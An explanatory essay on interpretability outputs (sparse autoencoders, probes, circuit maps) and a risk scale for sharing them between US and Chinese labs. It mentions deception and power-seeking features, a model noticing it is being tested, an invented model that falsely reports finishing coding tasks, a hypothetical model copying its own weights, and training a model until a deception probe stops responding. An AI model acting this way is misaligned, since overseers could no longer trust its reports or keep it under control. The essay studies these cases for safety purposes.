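# Which AI interpretability results can be shared with rival states: sorting outputs by what they give away

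## What does interpretability research produce?

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Developers of large language models design a training process, which sets billions of numbers inside the model (its weights) without anyone choosing what each number is for. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Interpretability researchers try to work out those mechanisms after training.

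Interpretability findings can matter to people outside the company that paid for the work. If one developer finds a reliable way to recognise deception inside a model, there is a fair case for telling every other developer, including those in a rival state. But the same research yields detailed descriptions of one company's model, and companies mostly keep the weights of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) private. The United States and China are the obvious case, since Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba in China all build frontier models and publish interpretability work. Whether a result can safely go to a rival depends partly on its form, which ranges from a sentence to a file of hundreds of millions of numbers.

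### Activations, features and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's working state for that token is a list of numbers called an activation. Qwen3-8B is an open model from Alibaba, so anyone can download and examine its weights. It has 36 layers, with an activation of 4,096 numbers at each, according to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen team released interpretability tools for its own models. A single token therefore produces about 147,000 unlabeled numbers.

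Each layer contains a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), made of units called neurons that each compute one number. Researchers can study these numbers one at a time by collecting the texts that push a given neuron's number up and looking for something they have in common, but often there is nothing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons with several meanings polysemantic.

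The usual explanation is a hypothesis called superposition. A space with thousands of dimensions can contain a very large number of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. A model can therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, provided that only a few concepts are present at a time. Each direction involves many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. A direction that corresponds to a recognisable concept or pattern is called a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) used very small networks as proxies for what might happen in real ones, and found that superposition arises in them when the useful features are rare in the training data.

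Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons respond to more than one concept, because doing so can lower a model's loss even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues show this with a small calculation. Suppose a model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and its text contains four equally common concepts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model predicts that token correctly and must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two concepts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training favours the neuron that responds to two concepts because its loss is lower.

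### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions that cut across neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features. It has two steps. Writing $x$ for the activation and $z$ for the list of feature strengths, the encoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

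and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Training sets the SAE's matrices $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ and its offsets $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which switches those features off. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, and the full set of features found in a model is its feature dictionary. The dictionary normally has many more features than the activation has numbers.

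Training adjusts the SAE to make a loss as small as possible. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing SAEs, gives the standard form:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that sets how heavily this penalty counts. The penalty pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation from few features.

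A toy example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between the two terms. The activation has three numbers, $x = (2.1,\ 1.9,\ 3.0)$, and the dictionary has four features. Every entry of $b_{enc}$ is −0.2 and every entry of $b_{dec}$ is zero.

| Feature | Encoder row | Direction (decoder column) | Before ReLU | Strength $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
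| Bridges | (0.5, −0.5, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | −0.1 | 0 |
| Korean text | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Python code | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | −3.2 | 0 |

For the tax feature, the encoder computes 0.5 × 2.1 + 0.5 × 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.8. Two features stay on, and the SAE's account of the activation is "Korean text about tax". The reconstruction is 1.8 × (1, 1, 0) + 2.8 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.8, 1.8, 2.8), which misses the original by (0.3, 0.1, 0.2), a squared error of 0.14. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the loss is 0.14 + 0.5 × 4.6 = 2.44. Setting $b_{enc}$ to zero would rebuild the activation exactly, but it would also turn on the bridges feature at a strength of 0.1, and the loss would rise to 2.55. The SAE does better by ignoring the faint trace of bridges and accepting a small error. (Real SAEs usually hold all the directions to the same length, which the example skips to keep the arithmetic simple.)

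The table also shows why looking at single neurons is misleading. The first number in the activation rises for both tax and bridges, so anyone looking only at that number would see a neuron with two unrelated meanings. Korean text and Python code share the third number, which one raises and the other lowers. This sharing works as long as the two rarely appear together.

Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The SAEs had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any token. One feature responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. The SAE doesn't label its features. A person or another language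 model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes a label, so somebody could share a feature's label or its direction without the other.

The older SAE loss penalises the total strength of active features. The newer SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a set of tools for Google's open Gemma 3 models, penalise the number of active features instead and give each feature its own threshold. A feature dictionary is still a partial and somewhat distorted description of a model, and SAEs may not find the right features at all. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known, and the SAEs recovered 9% of those features. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature dictionary,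 its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Probes, transcoders and circuit maps

A probe is a classifier that predicts from an activation whether a chosen concept is present. A linear probe, the common kind, is a direction and a threshold, so a probe for one layer of Qwen3-8B needs only 4,097 numbers. The researcher must choose the concept in advance and supply labelled examples. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in open Llama and Qwen models. The probes did no better than chance on models of 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason. A successful probe shows that the activation contains information about the concept, but not that the model uses it.

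Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a few active features, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of rebuilding the activation it receives. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes the result as a sparse approximation of the block's computation, which makes transcoders useful for tracing how one feature leads to another. Cross-layer transcoders extend the prediction to the outputs of several layers.

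Transcoder features may be less of an advance on neurons than researchers first assumed. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 open-source transcoders and found that a substantial share of the active features in late layers closely match individual neurons. The remaining features varied more from one training run to the next. Interest in plain neurons has also revived. In November 2026, the public interpretability site Neuronpedia announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models on its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

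A circuit map is a diagram of how features influence one another to produce a particular output. Its nodes are features (or, in older work, whole components of the model) and its arrows show which nodes affect which. Such a map can express, for example, a well-known finding about rhyme. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, recount that after Claude Haiku 3.5 finished a line of verse ending in "grab it", candidates such as "rabbit" were present in its activations before it began the second line. They saw signs of the same planning in the later Claude Opus 4.6. When they altered the activation to favour "mouse", the rhyme changed about half the time, which is causal evidence that a probe alone cannot provide.

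### Six categories of output

Interpretability research has no agreed list of what it produces, and nobody appears to have published one sorted by what a rival could learn. The categories below are a provisional attempt at such a list.

- Methods shown on open models. *Qwen-Scope* offers 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen models, along with an account of how the team trained them and what it used them for.
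- Lists of safety-relevant features. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for backdoors in code, deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and bioweapons, among others. They caution that a model can represent lying without being disposed to lie.
- Negative results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested SAEs as detectors of harmful intent in users' requests and found that ordinary linear probes did better.
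- Evaluation protocols. In the auditing game described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers train a model to have a hidden motivation and score an auditor on whether it uncovers the motivation.
- Aggregate findings. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude registers that it is being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of the real conversations they sampled.
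- Detailed artefacts of frontier models. These are feature dictionaries, such as the one with 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, and circuit maps of how a private model arrives at its answers.

Lists of features, negative results, protocols and aggregate findings are knowledge that could be written in a letter. Some contain figures, like the 26%, but these summarise what researchers observed and are not components of a working system. Protocols may come with code or test questions, which don't depend on one model's weights either.

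A feature dictionary is a file of numbers specific to one model. In Qwen3-8B, the SAE for a single layer has 65,536 features, each with 4,096 numbers in the encoder and 4,096 in the decoder. That comes to about 537 million numbers, and there is at least one such SAE for each of the 36 layers. A researcher uses a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation at the layer it came from, or subtracting one. When a Qwen3 model began mixing Chinese into its answer to an English prompt, the Qwen team found a strongly active Chinese-language feature and suppressed it this way, and the Chinese disappeared. The same 4,096 numbers would not ordinarily represent anything in particular in a different model, though how far separately trained models learn the same features is a separate research question.

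Methods shown on open models are part description and part data file. The recipe is words and code, while the dictionaries that come with it are files, though for models that anyone can already download. A full circuit map is a data file with measured strengths on its arrows, but its main finding may fit in one sentence, such as "the model picks the rhyme before it writes the line". On its own, that sentence is closer to an aggregate finding.

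A single project can produce several categories of output, and its developer can decide separately which to release. For example, Anthropic's natural language autoencoder method trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in plain English and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. Anthropic published the method, its written findings about Claude and the training code, but it released trained autoencoders only for open models. Developers may also need to withhold details from written findings. Templeton and colleagues left Claude 3 Sonnet's size out of their paper, removed the units from some plots and used a simplified tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), citing both safety and competition.

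## How can the risk of sharing be compared across outputs?

Templeton and colleagues withheld a model's size, which required a judgement about what a competitor could do with the figure. Anyone deciding what to send to a rival state has to make the same judgement about very different outputs, such as a written finding and a feature dictionary. Two studies of US–China cooperation on AI safety offer a starting point.

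### What rivals risk when they cooperate

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks of working on safety research with a rival. It doesn't claim that the list is complete.

- Advancing the global frontier. Some safety work also makes AI systems more capable, so joint research may push up the level of the best systems anywhere.
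- Helping a rival differentially. The state that is behind may gain more than the one that is ahead, which narrows the gap.
- Exposing sensitive information. To estimate how much damage AI-enabled hacking could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers need to know that infrastructure in detail.
- Giving openings for harm. A partner could hide a backdoor in software that both sides build, or misuse shared computers.

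They then rate four areas of research against these risks. Verification covers ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are written safety procedures and standards, infrastructure is shared computers and software, and evaluations test what a system can do and how safe it is.

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Helps a rival differentially | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
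|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

Protocols are the least risky to share because they write down what all parties already know. Verification can reveal similarly little if the parties agree in advance which properties they will check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Infrastructure is riskier because a computer cluster can be used for any purpose. Evaluations are also riskier because they can require specialist knowledge of weapons, and testing for a capability often involves drawing it out.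 Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the less challenging areas, but that this is no reason to avoid the other two. These ratings come from reasoning about each area, not from measurement.

The four areas don't include interpretability, and their ratings don't carry over to it easily. A finding about how often a model detects that it is being tested resembles an evaluation result, while a feature dictionary is closer to infrastructure. Two of the risks also apply poorly to interpretability. Bucknall and colleagues define the exposure risk in terms of strategic technology other than AI, so a developer that gives away secrets about its own model has no obvious place in the table. And most opportunities for harm come from working side by side, whereas a developer that sends a finished document doesn't give anyone access to its systems.

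*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) covers the missing case. Track II dialogues are unofficial meetings between people from different countries, here mainly the United States and China. Guest and Williams worry that these meetings might cause proliferation or unintended capabilities disclosure. Proliferation is the spread of information about how to build AI systems with stronger offensive or dual-use capabilities. Unintended capabilities disclosure is the spread, against a government's wishes, of information about how capable a country's or developer's systems already are.

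A developer can give away information without stating it. If it mentions that it has started testing its models for a particular dangerous skill, the other side may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the models are close to having it. A sudden increase in safety precautions could give the same impression, and so could a delegation that mostly wants to talk about AI-enabled cyberattacks. Some advice about testing is only useful for models above a certain capability level, so offering it implies having such a model. The same should be true of interpretability results. Readers of a paper on how a model plans a week-long project would learn that the model can plan one, even if every number were blacked out.

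Governments have reason to worry about disclosure because a rival that learns about a country's cyber defences can plan around the strengths and target the weaknesses. China also has reason for caution, since a Chinese developer that revealed how good a model it had trained with limited hardware would give US officials evidence about how well their chip export controls are working. Guest and Williams think it is unclear whether disclosure would also intensify a race between developers, because formal models of AI races give conflicting results and better information can correct an overestimate of a rival as well as an underestimate. They treat national security as the firmer reason for caution.

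### Leakage and capability transfer

The distinction between disclosure and proliferation is also useful beyond dialogues, if the terms are widened slightly to leakage and capability transfer. Leakage is what an output reveals about the developer's own model, data, training or level of capability, including technical details such as the model's size. Capability transfer is the help an output gives a rival in building stronger models, whether or not it reveals anything about the developer's model.

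An output that reveals a lot about a company's model will often also help a rival train a better one, as a full account of the training data would. But an output can do either without the other.

Capability transfer without leakage is the easier risk to overlook. Researchers can study a small open model, learn something general about how language models work, and publish it without using a private model. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reports that interpretability discoveries have in a few cases inspired more efficient designs for the basic building blocks of AI systems. The resulting systems are more accessible to developers with fewer resources, including Chinese developers subject to export controls, but are no safer. Guest and Williams mention a similar case, in which interpretability work done for safety seems to have contributed to models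 that can take in longer texts.

More results like this may be coming. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, discusses research suggesting that reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, doesn't make effective use of all of the model's layers. The survey recommends using that finding to design new training algorithms and architectures. This interpretability result offers a fairly direct path to stronger models, and it doesn't depend on secret information.

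Sharing safety research often reveals details of a system without helping anyone build a more capable one. Guest and Williams describe methods for detecting when an AI system behaves abnormally and for stopping it from seeking power. These methods are unlikely to make a system more capable, but explaining how they work on a particular system may reveal details of that system. Anthropic's estimate of how often Claude registers that it is being tested is probably another example, since it reveals a fact about Claude but seems unlikely to help anyone train a stronger model.

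Distinguishing leakage from capability transfer matters mainly because the remedies differ. A developer can often reduce leakage by changing what it shares, for example by removing figures or by repeating the experiment on an open model and sharing that version. Such changes do much less to reduce capability transfer, because the insight itself is usually what helps a rival. Capability transfer can also hurt every developer ahead of the rival, including those with no say in the release, whereas leakage hurts the developer whose model it is.

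### Four questions and a scale

The four questions below combine these two frameworks with an older one. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing AI research does more for people who want to misuse it than for people who want to prevent misuse. None of these sources contains the full set of questions or the scale, so both are a rough synthesis.

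| Question | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the output reveal about the source model? (leakage) | Nothing specific to a private model | A few facts, such as its level on one kind of task | Enough to reconstruct part of its workings, data or training |
| Does it help build stronger models? (capability transfer) | Specialists can describe no route | There is a plausible route, but it needs substantial further research | A rival could use it almost as it stands |
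| Could it weaken safeguards? | Specialists can describe no route | It helps someone who can already examine and alter the model | It helps someone who can only send the model text |
| What could the rival already obtain? (counterfactual gain) | Nearly all of it, from public sources or within weeks of its own work | Most of it, after some months | Very little without access to the source model |

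The last row scores what the rival gains, so "low" there means that sharing adds little to what the rival could get anyway.

The question about stronger models combines two of Bucknall and colleagues' risks, advancing the global frontier and helping a rival more than others, because both arise when somebody can use the output to build a better system. Even an advance that helps everyone equally has drawbacks. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) warn in *International AI safety dialogues* that faster progress leaves less time to prepare for very powerful systems, and that coordinating on safety gets harder as more actors acquire the know-how.

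The safeguards question is there because defensive knowledge can help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model built in 2019 to generate fake news articles so that researchers could study the threat. Its developers also made a detector, and when they used it to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. Someone with a copy of a deception probe could similarly train a model until the probe stops responding. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the field's techniques as dual-use and say they could help weaken safeguards, but don't regard this as an argument against open research. A weakened safeguard can harm both countries, so this score is separate from the score for competitive risk.

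The question of what a rival could already obtain comes almost directly from Shevlane and Dafoe, who call it counterfactual possession. An actor gains little from seeing a result if it lacks the skill to apply it or has enough skill to discover it independently. The actors in between gain the most, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". For most general methods, the leading labs in the United States and China are probably near the top of that range or above it. Skill helps much less with discovering facts about a private model, because the rival can't examine the model. Accounting for what a rival could already obtain will therefore usually lower the score for capability transfer more than the score for leakage.

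The risk also depends on the form of the output. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a strong insight is most useful to capable actors who had narrowly missed it, code to less capable ones, and a trained network to those who can't afford to train it. A rival with excellent researchers and too few chips may therefore value a large trained network more than the paper that explains it.

RAND argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up, while accepting that China's researchers will probably discover most of the same things eventually. This is why the scale separates weeks from months. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers shouldn't excuse a release on the grounds that another group is about to publish the same thing, and should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. On the scale, the score is lower for work that is already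 public or that the rival could do itself, but not for work that another lab may publish next month.

Competitive risk is leakage and capability transfer taken together, counted only as far as they are a counterfactual gain. A rival may be able to obtain one part of a document but not another, so each part needs its own counterfactual score. Let $L$ and $T$ be the scores for leakage and capability transfer, and let $G_L$ and $G_T$ be the counterfactual gain from the part that leaks and the part that transfers. With low < medium < high, competitive risk is

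$$R = \max\big(\min(L,\,G_L),\ \min(T,\,G_T)\big)$$

The formula caps each score at what the rival actually gains and takes the larger result as the overall risk. It is crude because it treats a document with two medium scores the same as a document with only one, though the first is presumably worse.

### An invented example

Suppose a company called Northlake has a private frontier model that sometimes reports finishing a coding task when it hasn't. Northlake's researchers train a linear probe that detects these false reports from the model's activations. They write a four-page note for a lab in a rival country, explaining how to train the probe and charting its accuracy on tasks that would take a skilled person one to forty hours. They leave out the probe's weights.

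Leakage is medium because the chart reveals that Northlake's model can sometimes finish a task that takes a person forty hours. Northlake needs examples of both true and false reports to measure the probe's accuracy on such tasks, so the model must have finished some of them. Suppose Northlake hasn't announced this.

The capability transfer score is also medium, because a rival could use such a probe to discard training examples in which its model only pretended to finish, and might get a better coding model after further research. The safeguards score is low, since Northlake's customers can't read or alter the model's activations, and nobody can practise against Northlake's probe without its numbers.

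The counterfactual gain from the recipe is low. Boxo and colleagues, among others, have already published work on training deception probes in open models, so a capable lab could make a similar probe for its own model within weeks. The gain from the chart is high because nobody outside Northlake could produce it. Capability transfer therefore drops to low, leakage remains medium, and the note's competitive risk is medium.

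All of that risk comes from the chart. If Northlake ended the chart at the longest tasks it has published results for, the risk would fall to low, and the other lab would lose very little that it needs for safety. Cutting the chart wouldn't help, though, if Northlake had titled the note "False reports in week-long coding tasks", because the title would also reveal the task length.

The low score for the recipe's gain is the most open to dispute. The rival lab also learns that the probe works on this problem, so it can avoid trying approaches that fail. Someone who thinks this saves months of work would score the gain as medium. The note would then stay at medium whatever Northlake did to the chart.

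### Shouldn't the benefits count as well?

The scale in the table doesn't measure how much sharing an output would improve safety. An official who used it alone would approve harmless but trivial results and reject a medium-risk method that could prevent a disaster. The sources behind the scale have the same gap. Bucknall and colleagues don't investigate the benefits of particular areas, Guest and Williams leave the trade-off between risks and benefits out of scope, and Shevlane and Dafoe describe their framework as only one input to a decision.

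Sharing could bring large benefits. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) imagines a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. He also says that both countries have experience worth sharing and that future safety breakthroughs may well come from China. From the Chinese side, Xiao (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that AI is one of the few areas where meaningful cooperation remains possible, and that the two countries may miss that chance if they discuss AI only as a rivalry.

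There is also some agreement across borders about what can be shared. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) had contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Shanghai AI Lab, among many others. It uses "areas of mutual interest" for research and information that developers can collaborate on with minimal downside, and compares this to Boeing and Airbus cooperating on aviation safety. It makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which is likely to include the most detailed interpretability outputs of a private model.

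However, a country doesn't always benefit from making a rival's technology safer. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which might let Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". More controllable AI is more likely to end up in military systems, where it could still fail. A similar worry kept the United States from sharing its nuclear weapon locks with Pakistan. The benefit also depends on whether the method works, and many interpretability methods are still unreliable.

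The objection is right that a low score can't by itself be a reason to share, but it is less convincing as a reason to build benefits into the scale. Sheehan's percentages are illustrative, and nobody has a unit for measuring a model as 25 percent safer. If two officials disagreed about an output, a single combined score would hide whether they disagreed about its danger or its value. It seems better to score the risk first and then ask whether the expected benefit justifies that risk.

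### Can experts foresee how a rival would use a result?

Scores for capability transfer are predictions about research that nobody has done yet, and experts may be bad at making them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested a related skill. They described two competing ideas to researchers, such as two ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The test had 45 pairs of ideas across five topics, with five researchers assigned to each topic. The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about what coin flips would achieve. Even the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were in, reached only 60% overall. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on past results and given a paper-search tool scored 64.4%.

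Predicting what a rival will do with an interpretability result is probably harder than this, because the researchers in the experiment at least knew the goal and the benchmarks. The interpretability work that seems to have contributed to longer context was meant to make models safer, and a reviewer looking for misuses could easily have missed that application.

On the other hand, Wen and colleagues asked for fine distinctions between competing ideas for the same job, and 45 pairs is a small sample. Telling a one-sentence finding from a full feature dictionary is a much coarser judgement. The experiment is a good reason to distrust a ten-level scale, and some reason to distrust the line between medium and high on a three-level scale.

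The objection also applies less to leakage. A developer knows its own model and can check each fact in a document against what it has already published. It may still miss an inference, as Northlake could have with its chart, but it can ask a colleague to look for one. It can therefore be more confident in a low score for leakage than in a low score for capability transfer, which means only that no specialist has described a route yet.

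## Do methods shown on open models give anything away?

Methods shown on open models look like the easiest of the six categories to share, since anyone can already download the model. The model's availability is a good reason to expect little leakage, but much weaker evidence that sharing the methods would transfer little capability.

### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025 Google released Gemma Scope 2, which McDougall and colleagues believed was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab up to then. It covers ten Gemma 3 models, in sizes of 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Each size has a base version, which continues a text, and a version tuned for chat. The release contains four kinds of tool.

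- SAEs read activations at three points in every layer: the output of attention (the part of a layer that fetches information from earlier tokens), the output of the MLP block, and the combined result that passes to the next layer.
- Transcoders cover the MLP block in every layer. Some have a "skip connection", which handles the simplest part of the block's work so that the features can describe the rest.
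- Crosscoders resemble SAEs, but a single feature can help rebuild the activations of several layers. They are useful when a model spreads one concept across layers. Each crosscoder covers four layers.
- Cross-layer transcoders are available only for the two smallest sizes.

Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 features, and four layers in each model also have one of about a million. To make all this, Google stored roughly 110 petabytes of data and trained more than 1 trillion parameters, over ten times as many as the ten models have in total.

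Users can download the *Gemma Scope 2* tools or try them in a browser on Neuronpedia. One feature responds to text about online scams, including the words "Nigerian Prince". Turning up another set of features makes the chat model talk like a pirate, so that it describes a love of plunder instead of explaining that it has no preferences. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a forum post, recommends SAEs with 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time, for finding features linked to a behaviour. For tracing circuits, it recommends the transcoders, perhaps in the smaller size, because the computation needed rises quickly. The chat versions are meant for studying jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), refusals, and whether a model's written reasoning matches how it reached its answer.

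### Circuit tracing on open models

Anthropic had already released tools for the last of these jobs. Its researchers first used attribution graphs, a kind of circuit map, to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a private model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) then let anyone use the method on open models, starting with small ones from Google and Meta. A user enters a prompt, and the software draws a graph of the features that led to the model's next token. The user can then change a feature's strength and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

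Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research later pooled their attempts to reproduce the work. In Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues' example, Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Features for Texas become active first, followed by features that promote the answer Austin. A shortcut also leads straight from Dallas to Austin. The groups reproduced many of the original findings, though small models gave them less interesting behaviour to explain. They also found that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds in general, and that sometimes the features miss so much of the computation that nobody can trace the important path.

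By then people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. The software, which began at an American company, also already supports Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model.

### What can a rival infer about a private model?

Methods shown on open models give away very little. Anyone with Gemma 3's weights, similar text and enough computing power could train close equivalents of the Gemma Scope 2 tools. A rival that downloads the tools saves money but doesn't learn how Gemini works. Likewise, an attribution graph of Llama contains no measurements of Claude.

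The training text is a possible exception. McDougall and colleagues trained the SAEs on text drawn from the same distribution as Gemma 3's own training data, which Google hasn't published. The SAEs could show which topics are common enough in that data to have their own features. But Gemma 3's public weights come from the same kind of text, so the SAEs probably add little to what a determined rival could already extract from the weights.

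The engineering details give away more. The compute needed to train a tool that spans many layers would normally grow with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues explain how they made this growth close to linear, how they divided the work among chips, and how they built multi-layer tools from single-layer ones without filling them with duplicate features. This would help a lab planning similar tools for its own frontier model, though most of it is about interpretability rather than training stronger models.

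These releases also show a lab's research priorities. McDougall and colleagues want to see large-scale circuit analysis and work on strange model behaviour, and are less excited about new SAE designs, which Google DeepMind's team has made a lower priority. *Qwen-Scope* shows that researchers at China's Alibaba thought it worth working on models that slip into the wrong language or repeat themselves endlessly. Both labs chose to publish these hints, and neither is very surprising, since most developers deal with such faults.

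A more specialised tool could reveal more. Suppose a company released a detector for models that secretly copy their own weights to another server, and demonstrated it on an open model trained to do this. Readers might reasonably wonder whether the company had seen its private model try this, as they might after an announcement of new safety tests.

### What does a rival already have?

*Qwen-Scope*, released in May 2026, is the closest Chinese counterpart to Gemma Scope 2. Neuronpedia hosts features from both, including those for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model (Neuronpedia, 2026).

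| | Gemma Scope 2 | *Qwen-Scope* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 10, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 7, with 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters |
| SAEs read activations at | Three points in every layer | One point in every layer |
| Largest dictionary | About 1 million features | About 131,000 features |
| Transcoders and crosscoders | Yes | No |
| Chat-tuned models | One for each size | One model |
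| Mixture-of-experts models | No | Yes |

Google's release has more kinds of tool, while Alibaba's covers mixture-of-experts models, which Google's leaves out. (These models use only some of their parameters for each token, so a large one takes less compute to run.) Alibaba's Qwen team also went further in testing whether features can improve a model during training. This suggests that a leading Chinese lab doesn't need an American one to teach it how to train SAEs, and that an American lab could learn from the Qwen team's experiments.

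The most capable open models are much larger than anything in the table. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the largest Gemma 3. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot released the model's weights in July 2026 and those of an improved version, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November.

Estimates of how far open models trail private models vary. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its combined index of capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private tests, perhaps because developers can't tune their models for questions they haven't seen. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a historical range of 6 to 18 months.

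Even if the longest of these estimates is right, researchers in either country can examine a model that would have been at the frontier fairly recently, so they gain much less from someone else's demonstration on a 2-billion-parameter model. Developers could also conveniently reassure each other by demonstrating safety methods on open models from the other's country. An American company could use Kimi K3, and a Chinese company could use Gemma. The recipient would then see measurements of a model from its own country, but none of the sender's models.

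### Hungry Hungry Hippos and Hyena

Capability transfer is harder to rule out. The best-known example began with an explanation of how language models use earlier text.

Most language models are Transformers, in which attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state space model instead keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it at each token, which takes less computation on long texts. In 2022, however, such models were noticeably worse at language than Transformers.

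In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a Transformer that look for an earlier appearance of the current token and predict the token that followed it. They argued that this ability accounts for most of what models learn from examples in a prompt. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the idea to find out what state space models were missing, testing small models on two tasks. In the induction head task, a model must recall the token that came after a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and must answer "2".

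| Type of layer | Induction head task, accuracy (%) | Associative recall, accuracy (%) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 (the new design) | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model's prediction is split between, so lower is better. The accuracy figures come from two-layer models and the perplexities from larger ones with about 125 million parameters.

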